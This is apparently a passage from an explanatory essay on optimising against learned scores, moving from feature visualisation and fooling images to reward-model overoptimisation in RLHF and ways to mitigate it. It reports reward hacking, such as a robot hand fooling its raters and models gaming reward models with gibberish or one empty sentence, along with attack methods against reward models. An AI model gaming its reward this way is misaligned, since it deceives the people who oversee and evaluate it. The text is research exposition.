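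### From noise to a picture

A neural network consists of many units, each of which combines the numbers it receives from earlier units and passes on a single number, its activation. In an image network, some units respond to curves, for example, and others to fur. A researcher can look for the photographs that activate a unit most, but if they all show dogs on grass, the unit may be responding to the dogs or to the grass.

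A search that makes its own picture can separate the two, because it adds grass only if grass raises the activation. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) describe how to do this with GoogLeNet. The search starts with random noise and measures the unit's activation. It then calculates whether making each pixel slightly brighter or darker would raise the activation, changes all the pixels accordingly, and repeats. Most of the pictures in the article took 2,560 steps.

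Without further restrictions, the search produces mostly noise and fine, meaningless patterns that activate the unit strongly. A long search also produces some of what the unit normally detects, but the patterns still dominate. Olah and colleagues do not fully understand why. Part of the cause seems to be that some layers of the network skip positions or pool neighbouring ones, so some pixels affect the activation more than their neighbours. This unevenness produces a checkerboard pattern in the image.

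To make a picture of a class, the search can raise either the class's probability or the raw score from which the network calculates it. Olah and colleagues got better pictures from the raw score. The usual explanation is that the easiest way to raise a probability is often to make the other classes less likely, as in the bell-curve example, where only the ratio of the two curves counted. Another possibility is that probabilities are harder to optimise.

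### Penalties, shifts and learned priors

One way to remove the noise is to penalise it directly, either by lowering the image's score for differences between neighbouring pixels or by blurring the image after every step. Both methods also weaken real edges.

Another way to reduce artefacts is to move the image before each optimisation step. Olah and colleagues shifted it by up to 16 pixels, enlarged or shrank it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and shifted it again. A pattern that works only when it lines up exactly with the network's grid loses its effect when the image moves, but a pattern that looks like an eye still works.

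The strongest restriction is a learned prior, a second model trained on real images that keeps the search close to similar images. It gives the most realistic results, but if a realistic dog appears, it may be unclear how much of it came from the network under study and how much from the prior.

Pictures made with the weaker restrictions are often recognisable but odd, with the same eye or snout repeated across the image. When the target is a channel, a group of units that apply the same detector at every position in the image, the search tries to increase the sum of their activations. A second eye can therefore raise the total as much as the first.

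A single picture can also be misleading. Optimising for one unit in the article produced a picture with eyes and downward curves, which suggested that the unit detected the tops of dogs' heads. When Olah and colleagues generated several pictures made to differ from one another, some had no eyes, but all shared a fur texture. The photographs that activated the unit included one of a spoon with a similar texture and colour.

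### Do the pictures explain how a network handles photographs?

*Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) showed that a unit's visualisation can be unrelated to its response to photographs. The researchers built a small circuit into Inception-V1 (GoogLeNet), part of which distinguished photographs from the kind of synthetic pictures that arise during visualisation, with 99.49% accuracy. The circuit passed on the activation of a unit that responds to feathers when the input was a photograph, and of one that responds to doughnuts when it was synthetic. A visualisation of the circuit's output would therefore show a doughnut, although the circuit did not respond to doughnuts in photographs.

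The researchers could give every unit in the last layer a false visualisation in this way, and the network's accuracy on photographs fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. A small change to the circuit made the visualisation show the *Mona Lisa*.

Visualisations usually activate units much more strongly than any photograph does, so Geirhos and colleagues' second method, which needed no detector, added units that stay inactive at the activation levels photographs produce and respond only to higher ones. All 512 units in one layer of another network, ResNet-50, then had nearly identical visualisations. Accuracy on photographs did not change, so measuring it would not have revealed the added units.

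People don't usually tamper with networks like this, so the researchers also tested an unaltered Inception-V1. They took units from the last layer, each of which stands for a known class, and compared how visualisations and photographs of that class activated every earlier layer. On their scale, 1 means as similar as two photographs of the same class, and 0 means as similar as photographs of different classes. Similarity was about 0 for roughly the first two-thirds of the layers, so a visualisation of a cat was no more like a photograph of a cat than a photograph of a pizza was. It rose in the last third.

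Some difference in the early layers is harmless, because a drawing of a cat also differs from a photograph in fine texture. But the mismatch continued into layers that are supposed to detect parts of objects. The test covered one visualisation method and one network, and it measured similarity of activations, which is only indirect evidence of how the network reached its answer. Still, the result suggests that a visualisation and a photograph can get the same high score for largely different reasons.

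Geirhos and colleagues also proved that for any network, there is another with the same highest- and lowest-scoring inputs, and the same scores for them, that gives very different scores to other inputs. In the worst case, the best prediction of a new picture's score is the midpoint between the highest and lowest scores. Visualisations of trained networks can still be informative, because training makes some networks far more likely than others. Geirhos and colleagues consider visualisations useful for exploring a network, but not for confirming a theory about it.

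### Classifiers that can generate pictures

The best evidence against pessimism comes from changing the classifier instead of the search. In *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, Santurkar, Tsipras and Tran (2019) used adversarial training, which trains a classifier to resist the small alterations that mislead ordinary classifiers. For each training photograph, the method searches for a small alteration that causes the current classifier to get the photograph badly wrong, then adjusts the classifier to label the altered photograph correctly.

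Santurkar and colleagues then generated recognisable images by following the gradient to raise the score of a chosen class. The same classifier could also fill in missing parts of a picture, sharpen it, or turn one kind of object into another. It had learned only to classify, and the researchers did not use a separate image generator.

The earlier program with 150,528 small weights helps to explain why this works, since tiny shifts in its input could reverse its answer. Adversarial training penalises this sensitivity, so a search has to make larger changes to get a high score, and people are more likely to notice larger changes. Adversarial training also searches for new weaknesses throughout, unlike LeNet's retraining on finished fooling images, which failed to protect it.

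*MAGIC* (2022), which also generates images from a classifier, describes two explanations researchers have offered for the recognisable pictures. Adversarial training may make the classifier learn higher-level features, or it may keep the gradient closer to directions that lead from one realistic image to another. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) found that an adversarially trained classifier was also better than an ordinary one at steering a diffusion model, an image generator that starts with noise and gradually removes it.

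Adversarial training improves the recogniser itself, so the improvement remains when somebody else runs the search. But the training covers only small alterations of training photographs. It also happens to make longer searches end in recognisable pictures, but it does not guarantee that every search will.

### A picture from coarse to fine

Even an ordinary recogniser can produce good pictures if the search is set up well. *Direct Ascent Synthesis* (Fort and Whitaker, 2025) used CLIP, a model that scores how well a caption fits an image. The method takes components of different sizes, from 1 by 1 pixel to 224 by 224, stretches each to full size and adds them together to make a picture. The 1 by 1 component can only change the colour of the whole picture. A slightly larger one can make the top lighter than the bottom, and only the largest ones can add fine detail.

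The search adjusts all the components at once. At each step, it makes 32 copies of the picture, shifts each by up to 56 pixels in either direction and adds random noise. It then calculates how to change the components so that the copies fit the caption better, averaging this change over three versions of CLIP. After only 100 steps, Fort and Whitaker had coherent pictures of, for example, Cambridge on a winter night and a volcanic eruption in Iceland, although none of the three models had been trained to generate images.

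Fort and Whitaker tested the method with parts removed. Changing pixels directly produced the familiar noisy patterns. Adding shifts, noise and three models gave the picture some structure but did not make it coherent. Adding the components of different sizes made it look natural. The comparison is three example pictures with no measurements, so it shows that the components can make a large difference but not how reliably they do. The method worked with a single version of CLIP, though some versions gave particularly bad results for no obvious reason.

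The components do not exclude any image that the earlier searches could have found, even static, which the 224 by 224 component could produce by itself. They change how easily the search reaches different images. If brightening the whole sky would raise the score, a coarse component can do it by changing a few numbers. The coarse components contribute little to fine patterns, which also tend to lose their effect when the picture shifts.

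The successful pictures therefore show what a short search of this kind finds, which may not be what CLIP scores highest. Static did not seem to fool AlexNet until researchers ran the search for longer, and a longer or differently arranged search against CLIP might also produce unrealistic pictures. Fort and Whitaker note that small changes to pixels still fool CLIP.

### Writing the answer on the picture

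The searches also tended to produce images containing words from the caption. CLIP gives a picture with the word "volcano" written across it quite a high score for the caption "a volcano", presumably because many pictures in its training data contained words from their captions. To prevent this, Fort and Whitaker added a second caption, "Optical Character Recognition", with a negative weight, which lowered the score of pictures that resembled text. The weight was −0.3 for most of their examples, but −0.6 for the volcano and Cambridge. They also gave "multiple exposure" a negative weight to stop the search from laying several images on top of one another.

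People devised these corrections after looking at the results and recognising what was wrong with them. The written word is a different kind of failure from static, because it is legible and would survive shifting and blurring. When a person captions a picture honestly, the word is also a real sign of what the picture shows. The search can produce the word without the thing it names, just as someone can smile for money without being happy.

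An image generator trained on real pictures can fail in the same way. In *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (2023), researchers rewarded a diffusion model when LLaVA, a model that can describe pictures, indicated that an image matched a request for a certain number of animals. The generator learned to write something like the number on the picture instead of drawing that many animals. In one example, it wrote "sixx ttutttas" above eight turtles. The researchers knew of no general way to prevent this kind of failure. A common partial remedy is to penalise the model for drifting too far from the original generator.

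The turtles are more worrying than the static in one respect, because the generator had already learned what pictures look like and much of the image was still a plausible picture of turtles. Keeping a search close to realistic pictures does not help if some of them score highly for the wrong reason.

Training on a score can also damage qualities that the score doesn't measure. *DiffusionNFT* (2025) describes an experiment in which the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium was trained only on how accurately a text-reading program could read the requested words in its pictures. After 150 rounds of training, this score reached 0.97, compared with at most 0.59 before. When both versions used the same technique for following requests more closely, the trained generator did worse than the original on all seven other measures. Its score on a test of whether the requested objects were present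 was 0.54, down from 0.63.

### What comes from the recogniser and what from the constraint

Coherent pictures of Cambridge are good evidence that CLIP contains a lot of information about what Cambridge looks like. That information can't come from the method of summing coarse and fine components, which is the same for volcanoes and flags. Fort and Whitaker also started from CLIP's description of an existing picture, which reduces 150,528 numbers to 512. They recovered the main objects, layout and style, but the fine details were different each time.

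This information is not enough to make a score safe to maximise, because the same CLIP model gives high scores to both noise and a picture of Cambridge. Something other than the score has to steer the search towards the picture.

Bayes' rule makes clear what is missing. How common an input is among the members of a class, p(input | class), is proportional to

p(class | input) × p(input),

where p(input) is how common the input is overall. A classifier estimates only the first factor. In the bell-curve example, multiplying it by p(input) would bring the search back to the most common happy face, at x = 1. As Olah and colleagues point out, optimising a learned prior together with a class's probability amounts to building a generative model of that class.

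Coarse and fine components are a crude substitute for p(input). They favour pictures with strong large shapes and weaker detail, like photographs, but do not rule out any picture. If p(input) were weighted much more heavily than the score, the search in the bell-curve example would end near x = 0, the most common face overall, and the program would rate the person as almost equally likely to be happy or not.

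The recogniser supplies what is specific to volcanoes or Cambridge, and the constraint supplies what all natural pictures have in common. Using the score as an objective requires getting both right. This is fairly easy for pictures, because researchers know in general terms how photographs differ from static and can look at the results. It seems much harder to state what the acceptable ways of making people happy have in common. A constraint on the search also protects people only while the machine stays within it, and a machine that optimises only for a higher score gains by abandoning the constraint whenever it can.

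### Typical faces and the most facelike image

In 2022, Grace drew a more optimistic lesson from machine-made faces. Yudkowsky had argued that value is fragile, so a machine whose goals left out one thing people care about might create a terrible future. If its goals left out boredom, for instance, it might repeat the same perfect moment for ever. Grace answered that faces are fragile too, because a face without a nose looks badly wrong, but programs that learn from photographs do not leave out noses. Almost none of the faces she had seen on a face-generating website were misshapen, though one consisted of neon green goo. She thought people would leave out boredom if they wrote down their values from memory, as a child drawing a face might forget the nose.

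A critic replied that if one asked such a system for the most facelike image possible, the result would not look much like a human face. The website performs a different task. Its generator turns a list of random numbers into a picture. During training, a second network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish generated pictures from photographs, while the generator learns to raise the discriminator's score. The discriminator keeps learning too, so a trick that raises the score in one round may fail in the next. After training, the generator turns a new list of random numbers into another fairly typical face without maximising any score.

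To test the critic's claim, one would stop training the discriminator and search for the picture it scores highest. People on both sides of the discussion expected that picture to look unnatural. In *Examining Pathological Bias in a Generative Adversarial Network Discriminator*, Grissom, Lei and colleagues (2024) found that the scores given by the discriminator of StyleGAN3, a face generator, varied systematically with qualities of the image and the face. The highest-scoring picture would therefore probably have some of those qualities as well as looking like a face.

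One defender of Grace's analogy pointed out that setting all of a generator's random numbers to their average produces a normal face. But that face is at the centre of the generator's range, and need not score especially high. Another participant explained why the difference between a central output and a high-scoring one matters for a machine with a goal. Someone who wants a very good essay does not want the most probable one, and needs a way of judging essays that still works for unusually good ones.

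The bell-curve program shows how much the two tasks can differ. Suppose a generator makes faces with the same mix of smiles as before, except that one picture in a thousand is green goo, with x spread evenly between −10 and 10. We draw some pictures and keep the one that scores highest.

| Pictures drawn | Typical highest x among the faces | Chance that the winner is goo |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 0.1% |
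| 100 | 3.2 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 4.0 | 26% |
| 10,000 | 4.6 | 93% |
| 1,000,000 | 5.7 | practically 100% |

The generator is equally good in every row of the table. It is nearly perfect if judged one picture at a time, but keeping the highest-scoring of 10,000 pictures almost always produces goo. The table also shows that modest selection does little harm. This supports another suggestion from Grace's defenders, that a machine could make plans the way a diffusion model makes pictures, by generating realistic possibilities and using the score only to steer among them. The turtles show that this can still go wrong when training optimises the score too hard.

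Grace's argument shows that learning from examples can capture something complicated without leaving out an important part, but not that the result stays accurate when it is maximised. Faces are also an unusually easy case. The task only requires a picture that looks like a face, and people can judge that at a glance, whereas they are much worse at judging whether somebody's life is going well.

Restricting the optimiser to realistic images would stop it from producing static that the classifier labels as a happy person. It could still produce convincing pictures of happy people who don't exist, and a person checking the images would be less likely to notice the problem.

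## Reward models and the text that scores highest on them

Companies that train chatbots use much the same combination as the researchers who made pictures from a class score and a learned prior. The prior is a language model, which has learned from an enormous amount of text what people tend to write. The recogniser is a reward model, which has learned to predict which of two answers people would choose. Developers train the language model to write answers that score highly, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

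### From comparisons to a score

Few people could say whether an answer deserves 6.1 points or 6.4, but most can say which of two answers they like better. Developers therefore show people a prompt with two answers and record the choice. The reward model is usually a language model that its makers have altered to output a single number, R, for each answer. A standard formula turns the scores of answers A and B into a prediction of the choice:

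P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + e^(−(R(A) − R(B)))).

Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A lead of 1 point gives 73%, a lead of 2 gives 88%, and a lead of 5 gives 99.3%. The training loss for each pair is −log P, where P is the probability the formula gave the answer the person chose. The loss is 0.13 if that answer leads by 2 points and 2.13 if it trails by 2. Training adjusts the weights to minimize the average loss.

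Only differences between scores matter in this formula, so adding 100 to every score would not change the predicted probabilities. The comparisons also do little to determine how high the top scores should be, because doubling a lead from 5 points to 10 raises the predicted probability only from 99.3% to 99.995%. As with the face program, the score measures how likely people are to make a certain choice, and an answer that scores far above a good one may not be any better.

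### Staying close to ordinary text

A language model trained only to raise the score may exploit the reward model's errors, which is the reason *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives for subtracting a penalty. The penalty grows as the model drifts away from a reference model, often a copy of itself from before this stage of training. For each answer y, the model tries to maximise

R(y) − λ log(π(y)/π_ref(y)),

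where π(y) is the probability that the model in training writes y, π_ref(y) is the reference model's probability of writing it, and λ is the weight of the penalty. If the model has become 20 times as likely as the reference to write some answer, the logarithm is about 3, and with λ = 0.1 the answer loses 0.3 points. The average of this logarithm over the model's own answers is the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another.

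The best possible model under this objective writes each answer with a probability proportional to

π_ref(y) × e^(R(y)/λ).

This has the same form as Bayes' rule for images, with one factor for how common something is and one for how well it scores. The balance between them depends strongly on λ. Suppose the reference model nearly always writes a sensible answer, but once in 10^20 answers it writes a certain string of nonsense that the reward model scores 10 points higher. With λ = 1, the best model would still almost never write the nonsense, but with λ = 0.2 it would do so 98% of the time.

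### The rise and fall of the gold score

Researchers need to judge many answers to find out when a higher score stops meaning a better answer, and paying people to do this is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion weights. They used it to choose the better answer in 100,000 pairs, then trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion weights, to predict its choices. They optimised a language model's answers against one of these proxies and used the gold model to check whether the answers had improved.

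They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers to each prompt and the program keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Reinforcement learning instead changes the language model itself to raise that score. With both methods, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell.

Gao and colleagues described the gold score with two fitted curves. Both use *d*, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised model and the original. For best-of-n sampling the gold score is

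R(d) = d(α − βd),

and for reinforcement learning it is

R(d) = d(α − β log d).

The original model's average gold score counts as zero. The constant α describes how fast the gold score would rise if nothing went wrong, and β describes how fast the proxy's failures reduce that gain. Both constants depend on the reward model and the method. In best-of-n sampling, the gold score peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that distance. In reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. The second formula cannot be right very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite, but it fitted the rest of the data better than the alternatives the researchers tried.

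Gao and colleagues chose the formula for the best-of-n curve from experiments with up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it then correctly predicted the results with up to 60,000.

One of their prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The table shows which answer a small proxy with 12 million weights ranked highest as the number of answers grew.

| Answers written | Highest-scoring answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
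|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a ramble about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | a sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | a tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | a bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | a pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The search found the right answer after ten attempts and then discarded it. Results for a single prompt are much more erratic than the average, which follows the smooth curves. In the last row, the gold model scored a pothole slightly above a sponge, which shows that it too is only a recogniser.

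As proxy size increased, β fell smoothly, so the gold score reached a higher peak. With more training data, gold scores were also higher and fell less, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons helped, but training on the same ones four times did not.

Gao and colleagues compared language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion weights. They found that the larger one gained less from optimisation, because it started from better answers, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. This is mildly reassuring, since a more capable model might be expected to exploit the proxy faster, though the comparison involved only two sizes. The researchers also caution that their models were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately and that the curves may not hold for models that can.

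### Longer answers and better answers

Gao and colleagues use answer length to illustrate causal Goodhart. Suppose informative answers tend to be both good and long. A reward model may then learn to score long answers highly, and a language model trained on that score will write longer answers that are no more informative.

Length can also produce extremal Goodhart. Longer answers might really be better throughout the range that people compared, so the reward model correctly learns to favour them, but beyond some length more text stops helping. In other experiments, Gao and colleagues had seen models write very long answers to prompts that called for short ones.

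"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" suggests that extremal Goodhart is the main reason the gold score falls. Regressional Goodhart could not cause a fall by itself under the usual assumptions, which are that the proxy equals the true quality plus independent noise and that quality and noise both follow bell curves. Expected quality then rises by a fixed fraction of each gain in the proxy, or half a point per point if the variances are equal. The paper suggests that causal Goodhart would look similar to regressional Goodhart in its data. Extremal Goodhart is a reasonable explanation for the fall, but the paper did not include an experiment that separates the causes.

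Other papers, including *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024), have reproduced the rise and fall with publicly available models. But it doesn't happen with every imperfect reward. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Karwowski, Bai and colleagues trained agents in many small artificial worlds on rewards that differed from the true one to varying degrees. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments.

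### Finding the worst answers on purpose

Most ordinary training produces fairly mild failures. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, lists repetitive, overly long and stylistically exaggerated answers. Researchers have to search deliberately to find out how bad a high-scoring answer can be.

In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to write answers that one reward model scored above average and another scored very low. They did this for three of the best reward models on RewardBench, a standard test, and found a different weakness in each.

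| Reward model | Answers that could score highly | Share that human judges confirmed as worse |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | the prompt, simply repeated | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | long text with gibberish in the middle | 83% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | text without punctuation | 79% |

The last column gives the share of about 50 pairs in which the reward model scored the attacking answer higher and human judges, who didn't know where the answers came from, considered it worse. For comparison, Bukharin and colleagues trained language models on the ordinary score for three times the number of steps that gave the best results. Only 18% to 24% of those models' answers met both conditions. This over-training often produced good answers with small quirks, such as too much formatting.

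The attacks mostly failed when the researchers tried them on a different reward model. Giving high scores to answers that repeat the prompt is therefore a flaw specific to one model, like the features in fooling images that worked on only one network. People would not have marked such answers as good, so the flaw comes from how the reward model generalised from the comparisons it was trained on.

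### Gibberish that beats GPT-5

All these answers were still mostly language. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) tested whether a reward model would give a high score to text with no meaning. Their main target, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, ranked first on a newer version of RewardBench. They trained a language model to raise the score, but scrambled its output with a fixed substitution of tokens (words or pieces of words) before passing it to the reward model, which therefore always received nonsense. The training used only the reward model's scores, not its weights.

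The researchers tested two kinds of scrambling on 100 prompts, with eight answers to each, and repeated the experiment on a second reward model built from the Qwen language model.

| Text | Average score, Llama-based model | Beats the GPT-5 answer | Average score, Qwen-based model | Beats the GPT-5 answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's answers | +17.48 | – | +8.12 | – |
| Random tokens | −3.42 | 0% | −7.94 | 1% |
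| Optimised gibberish, between vocabularies | +33.64 | 97.6% | +16.86 | 97.9% |
| Optimised gibberish, shuffled vocabulary | +43.78 | 100% | +14.81 | 92.9% |

The highest-scoring texts mix fragments of several languages and computer code with a lot of repetition. One of them, which was supposed to be a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog, scored +43.75. GPT-5's story scored +30.63.

In the row for random tokens, the strings score far below real answers, so the reward model doesn't give high scores to everything unfamiliar. Before the search began, text from the shuffled vocabulary averaged −18.15, and only about 1% of it beat GPT-5, so scrambling alone isn't enough either. The high scores appeared as training went on. The dotted images also needed a search to score highly.

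So a developer who tested the reward model on a million random strings would probably find nothing wrong with it. There are so many possible strings of 2,048 tokens that the high-scoring ones could be far too rare to turn up in such a test but still numerous enough for a search to find. They can also be hard to recognise from their parts. When Zhang and colleagues cut off the last eighth of the gibberish from one of the attacks, its average score dropped from above +30 to about +7.

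The experiment doesn't show that a chatbot in ordinary training would start to write like this. The researchers deliberately pushed the search outside natural language and used no KL penalty. Even a small penalty would probably have prevented this result. Suppose a model always wrote the same piece of gibberish, and the reference model gave each of its 2,048 tokens a probability of one in ten, which is a high estimate for nonsense. The logarithm in the penalty would be about 4,700. With λ = 0.01, the gibberish would lose 47 points, more than the 26 it gained over GPT-5's answers.

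### Rewarding each step of an argument

A process reward model scores the individual steps of a solution, such as the lines of a mathematical proof. Developers hope this makes it harder to earn a high score with bad reasoning. According to *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models* (2026), researchers usually test these models on how well they locate errors or rank correct solutions above incorrect ones, which does not directly show what happens when a program constructs solutions to raise the score.

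Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, trained a small language model on problems from AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition for school students, using a process reward model's score as the only reward. With Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-1.5B as the reward model, the score rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8 out of 1, while the share of correct answers never exceeded 4%, or about one of the 30 problems in a year's competition.

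The researchers then had another language model rephrase the trained model's solutions to new problems without changing the mathematics. The average score, which had risen from 0.25 to 0.64 during training, fell to 0.47, so about 43% of the gain came from the style of writing. The other 57% remained after the rephrasing, but accuracy was too low for correct reasoning to account for most of it.

With Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, the score reached the maximum of 1.0 within 100 training steps, and accuracy fell to zero. The language model had learned to answer every problem with the sentence "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." In this experiment, a solution's score was the lowest score of any of its steps. A single sentence with no mathematics contains no wrong step, so it scored 1.0.

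These problems were probably too hard for such a small language model. If it could hardly ever solve one, training had few chances to reward correct reasoning, which also scores well, so the model could raise its score only by exploiting the reward model. A stronger model or easier problems might have led to a better result.

Tiwari and colleagues also inserted up to 100 optimised tokens into flawed solutions. In the small Skywork model this raised the score from 0.24 to 0.95, and the same tokens worked on problems from the following year. A larger Skywork model was much more resistant, and its score rose only from 0.29 to 0.35. In the Qwen model the tokens lowered the score. Anyone who relied on this test would have chosen the Qwen model as the safest of the three, although reinforcement learning defeated it completely. The test covered only eight solutions, but it shows that a reward model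 can resist one kind of search and still be defeated by another.

### What the KL penalty can and cannot do

The penalty seems to be good at excluding gibberish but less good at preventing milder failures. Gao and colleagues found that it worked like stopping the training early. Once the language model had drifted a given distance, its gold score was the same with or without the penalty. The penalty therefore kept the model from drifting too far but did not lead it to better answers along the way. They warn that this result may depend heavily on their training settings.

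*ODIN* (2024), which studies reward models that favour long answers, found the same trade-off. A heavier penalty stopped answers from growing too long, but also kept the language model so close to its starting point that its answers won fewer comparisons.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that whether the KL penalty works can depend on how common huge errors are in the reward model. Suppose the chance that a reward model overrates an answer by more than *t* points is 1/t². A language model could then write ordinary answers 99% of the time and answers overrated by more than a million points the other 1%. Its average reward would rise by at least 10,000 points and its KL divergence would be only about 0.2, but its answers would be no more useful than before. If the errors followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 point, the same mix of answers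 would have a KL divergence of about 5 billion.

The reward models that Kwa and colleagues measured appeared to have the safer kind of error, in which huge errors are extremely rare. The gibberish experiment doesn't contradict this, because a reference model would almost never write such text. But the researchers point out that many real-world quantities often take extreme values, so other sources of reward might be less safe.

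The outcome also depends on which answers have the largest errors. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, analyse a case where the largest errors tend to occur where true quality is lowest. Optimising the proxy then drives quality to its minimum. When quality and error both follow bell curves and quality varies more than error, quality keeps rising without limit, even though the proxy gradually stops distinguishing better from worse among the top-scoring answers.

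### Several reward models at once

If each reward model has its own weaknesses, an answer that scores too high on one may not score too high on the others. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested this with five reward models that differed only in random details of their training. As in Gao and colleagues' work, a larger gold model stood in for people. In some experiments, they mislabelled a quarter of the comparisons, because human annotators disagree at about that rate.

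The method of combining the scores can change which answer wins. Suppose three reward models each give a sensible answer 1 point, and give a strange answer 9, 0 and 0. The strange answer has the higher average, 3 points to 1, but the sensible one wins if only the lowest score counts. Coste and colleagues tried the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a penalty for disagreement.

With best-of-n sampling of up to 12,500 answers, the last two methods prevented any fall in the gold score. Averaging did not when some labels were wrong. Ensembles ended with gold scores about 30% higher than single reward models when the labels were clean, and about 75% higher when a quarter of the labels were wrong. In reinforcement learning, ensembles reduced the fall but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 prevented the fall without making the answers noticeably worse.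 Without an ensemble, the penalty had to be 20 times as large, and it made the answers considerably worse.

That is a substantial improvement, though these experiments didn't search for answers that all five models overrate. The five also shared training data and a starting language model, so they may share some errors. Bukharin and colleagues found that disagreement between two reward models is informative mainly about strange answers. The correlation between disagreement and the gold score was −0.70 among the answers from their attack, but only −0.05 among ordinary answers. Penalising disagreement therefore adds some noise to comparisons between ordinary answers.

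Running several reward models takes a lot of compute, but *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* reports similar gold scores from a single model with three separate final layers.

### Training on the failures

Retraining on fooling images protected some image classifiers but not others. Retraining has worked better so far with reward models. Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 pairs to the training data, each with an ordinary answer marked as better and one of their attacking answers marked as worse. After two rounds of attack and retraining, the attack no longer worked.

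In ordinary use, language models could also train on the retrained reward model's score for two to three times as many steps before their answers started to get worse. The best answers improved only slightly, so the main benefit was that developers could be less exact about when to stop training. The procedure took about three times as much computing as normal training. Adding more than about 1,000 attacking answers made the results worse, perhaps because those answers were too alike.

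Bukharin and colleagues tested the retrained model only against their own kind of attack, which uses two reward models and cannot find an answer that both score too highly. Zhang and colleagues suggest training on their gibberish as well, but have not tried it.

Later work supports the general approach. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) found that language models trained with hardened reward models drifted less from the reference, and that another language model, acting as judge, preferred their answers. The most strongly hardened reward model predicted held-out comparisons less accurately than the original, but training with it still produced better chatbots. Accuracy on ordinary pairs is evidently separate from resistance to optimisation, so a developer who selects reward models only for accuracy may discard the better one.

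Some researchers alter an existing reward model instead of training a new one. *HARVE* (2026) introduces a test of 1,203 pairs, each with a good answer and one that exploits a known weakness, and reports severe failures in particular categories across eight reward models. It then finds the directions in a model's internal numbers associated with exploitative answers and removes their influence on the score. This improved resistance to such answers more than further training did. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) fine-tunes the reward model so that it no longer overrates unfamiliar answers. In its experiments, language models trained on this model's scores did better without a KL penalty than with one.

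That last result is unusual, and most developers would not want to depend on it. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, concludes that developers need to both improve the score and limit the search, because limiting the search does not fix an unreliable score, and even a better score fails if the search is unlimited.

These defences all aim to bring the score closer to the choices people would make, but they don't correct mistaken choices. Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand that researchers trained on human feedback to grasp a ball. It learned to look as if it were grasping the ball, and the people watching approved.

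## Systems trained on signals of how people feel

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a robotic hand that was supposed to grasp an object but fooled the people watching by moving between the object and the camera. OpenAI wanted a firm grip but was measuring people's opinion of how the grip looked on camera. It addressed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene as visual cues.

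DeepMind's *Learning through human feedback* describes a different failure in a video game. When people stopped giving feedback early in training, the reward predictor had to estimate how they would judge situations they had never seen, and it sometimes overestimated. One agent learned to hit the ball back and forth forever instead of trying to win the point. More feedback would probably have corrected this agent because people could see what was wrong, whereas more feedback from the same camera would only have reinforced the hand's behavior.

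In both cases, people judged how well a machine did a task. Other systems learn from signs of how people feel, and some can influence those feelings through their output.

### Drawings that make people smile

Seventeen years after Hibbard proposed rewarding machines for happy faces, Jaques, McCleary and colleagues (2018) tried something similar on a very small scale in *Learning via social awareness*. They wanted to improve Sketch RNN, a program that had learned to draw from a large collection of people's quick sketches. It turns a list of 128 numbers into pen strokes, and different lists produce different drawings of cats or rhinoceroses.

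The researchers first checked that people's facial expressions correlated with their ratings of sketches. Seven people rated 30 sketches while a facial-expression recogniser analysed their faces through a webcam. Ratings correlated positively with signs of contentment (0.58) and amusement (0.55), and negatively with signs of concentration (−0.58) and sadness (−0.41). Another 28 people then looked at 334 sketches without rating them. One network learned from their expressions to predict how people would react to a sketch, and another learned to adjust the 128 numbers to improve the predicted reaction.

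The signal was quite poor, because people also smiled at the idea of a computer drawing pictures or at their own faces on the screen, and one person beamed at a scribble. The sketches still got better. In a double-blind test with 76 people, the new sketches produced significantly more amusement and less sadness than the old ones. A second test, which asked people which of two sketches they preferred, is better evidence because training hadn't aimed at that choice directly, as it had at the expressions. People chose the new program's sketch 2,843 times (62%) and the original's 1,770 times (38%). The new cats had larger, smiling faces with whiskers, and more of the rhinoceroses were recognizable.

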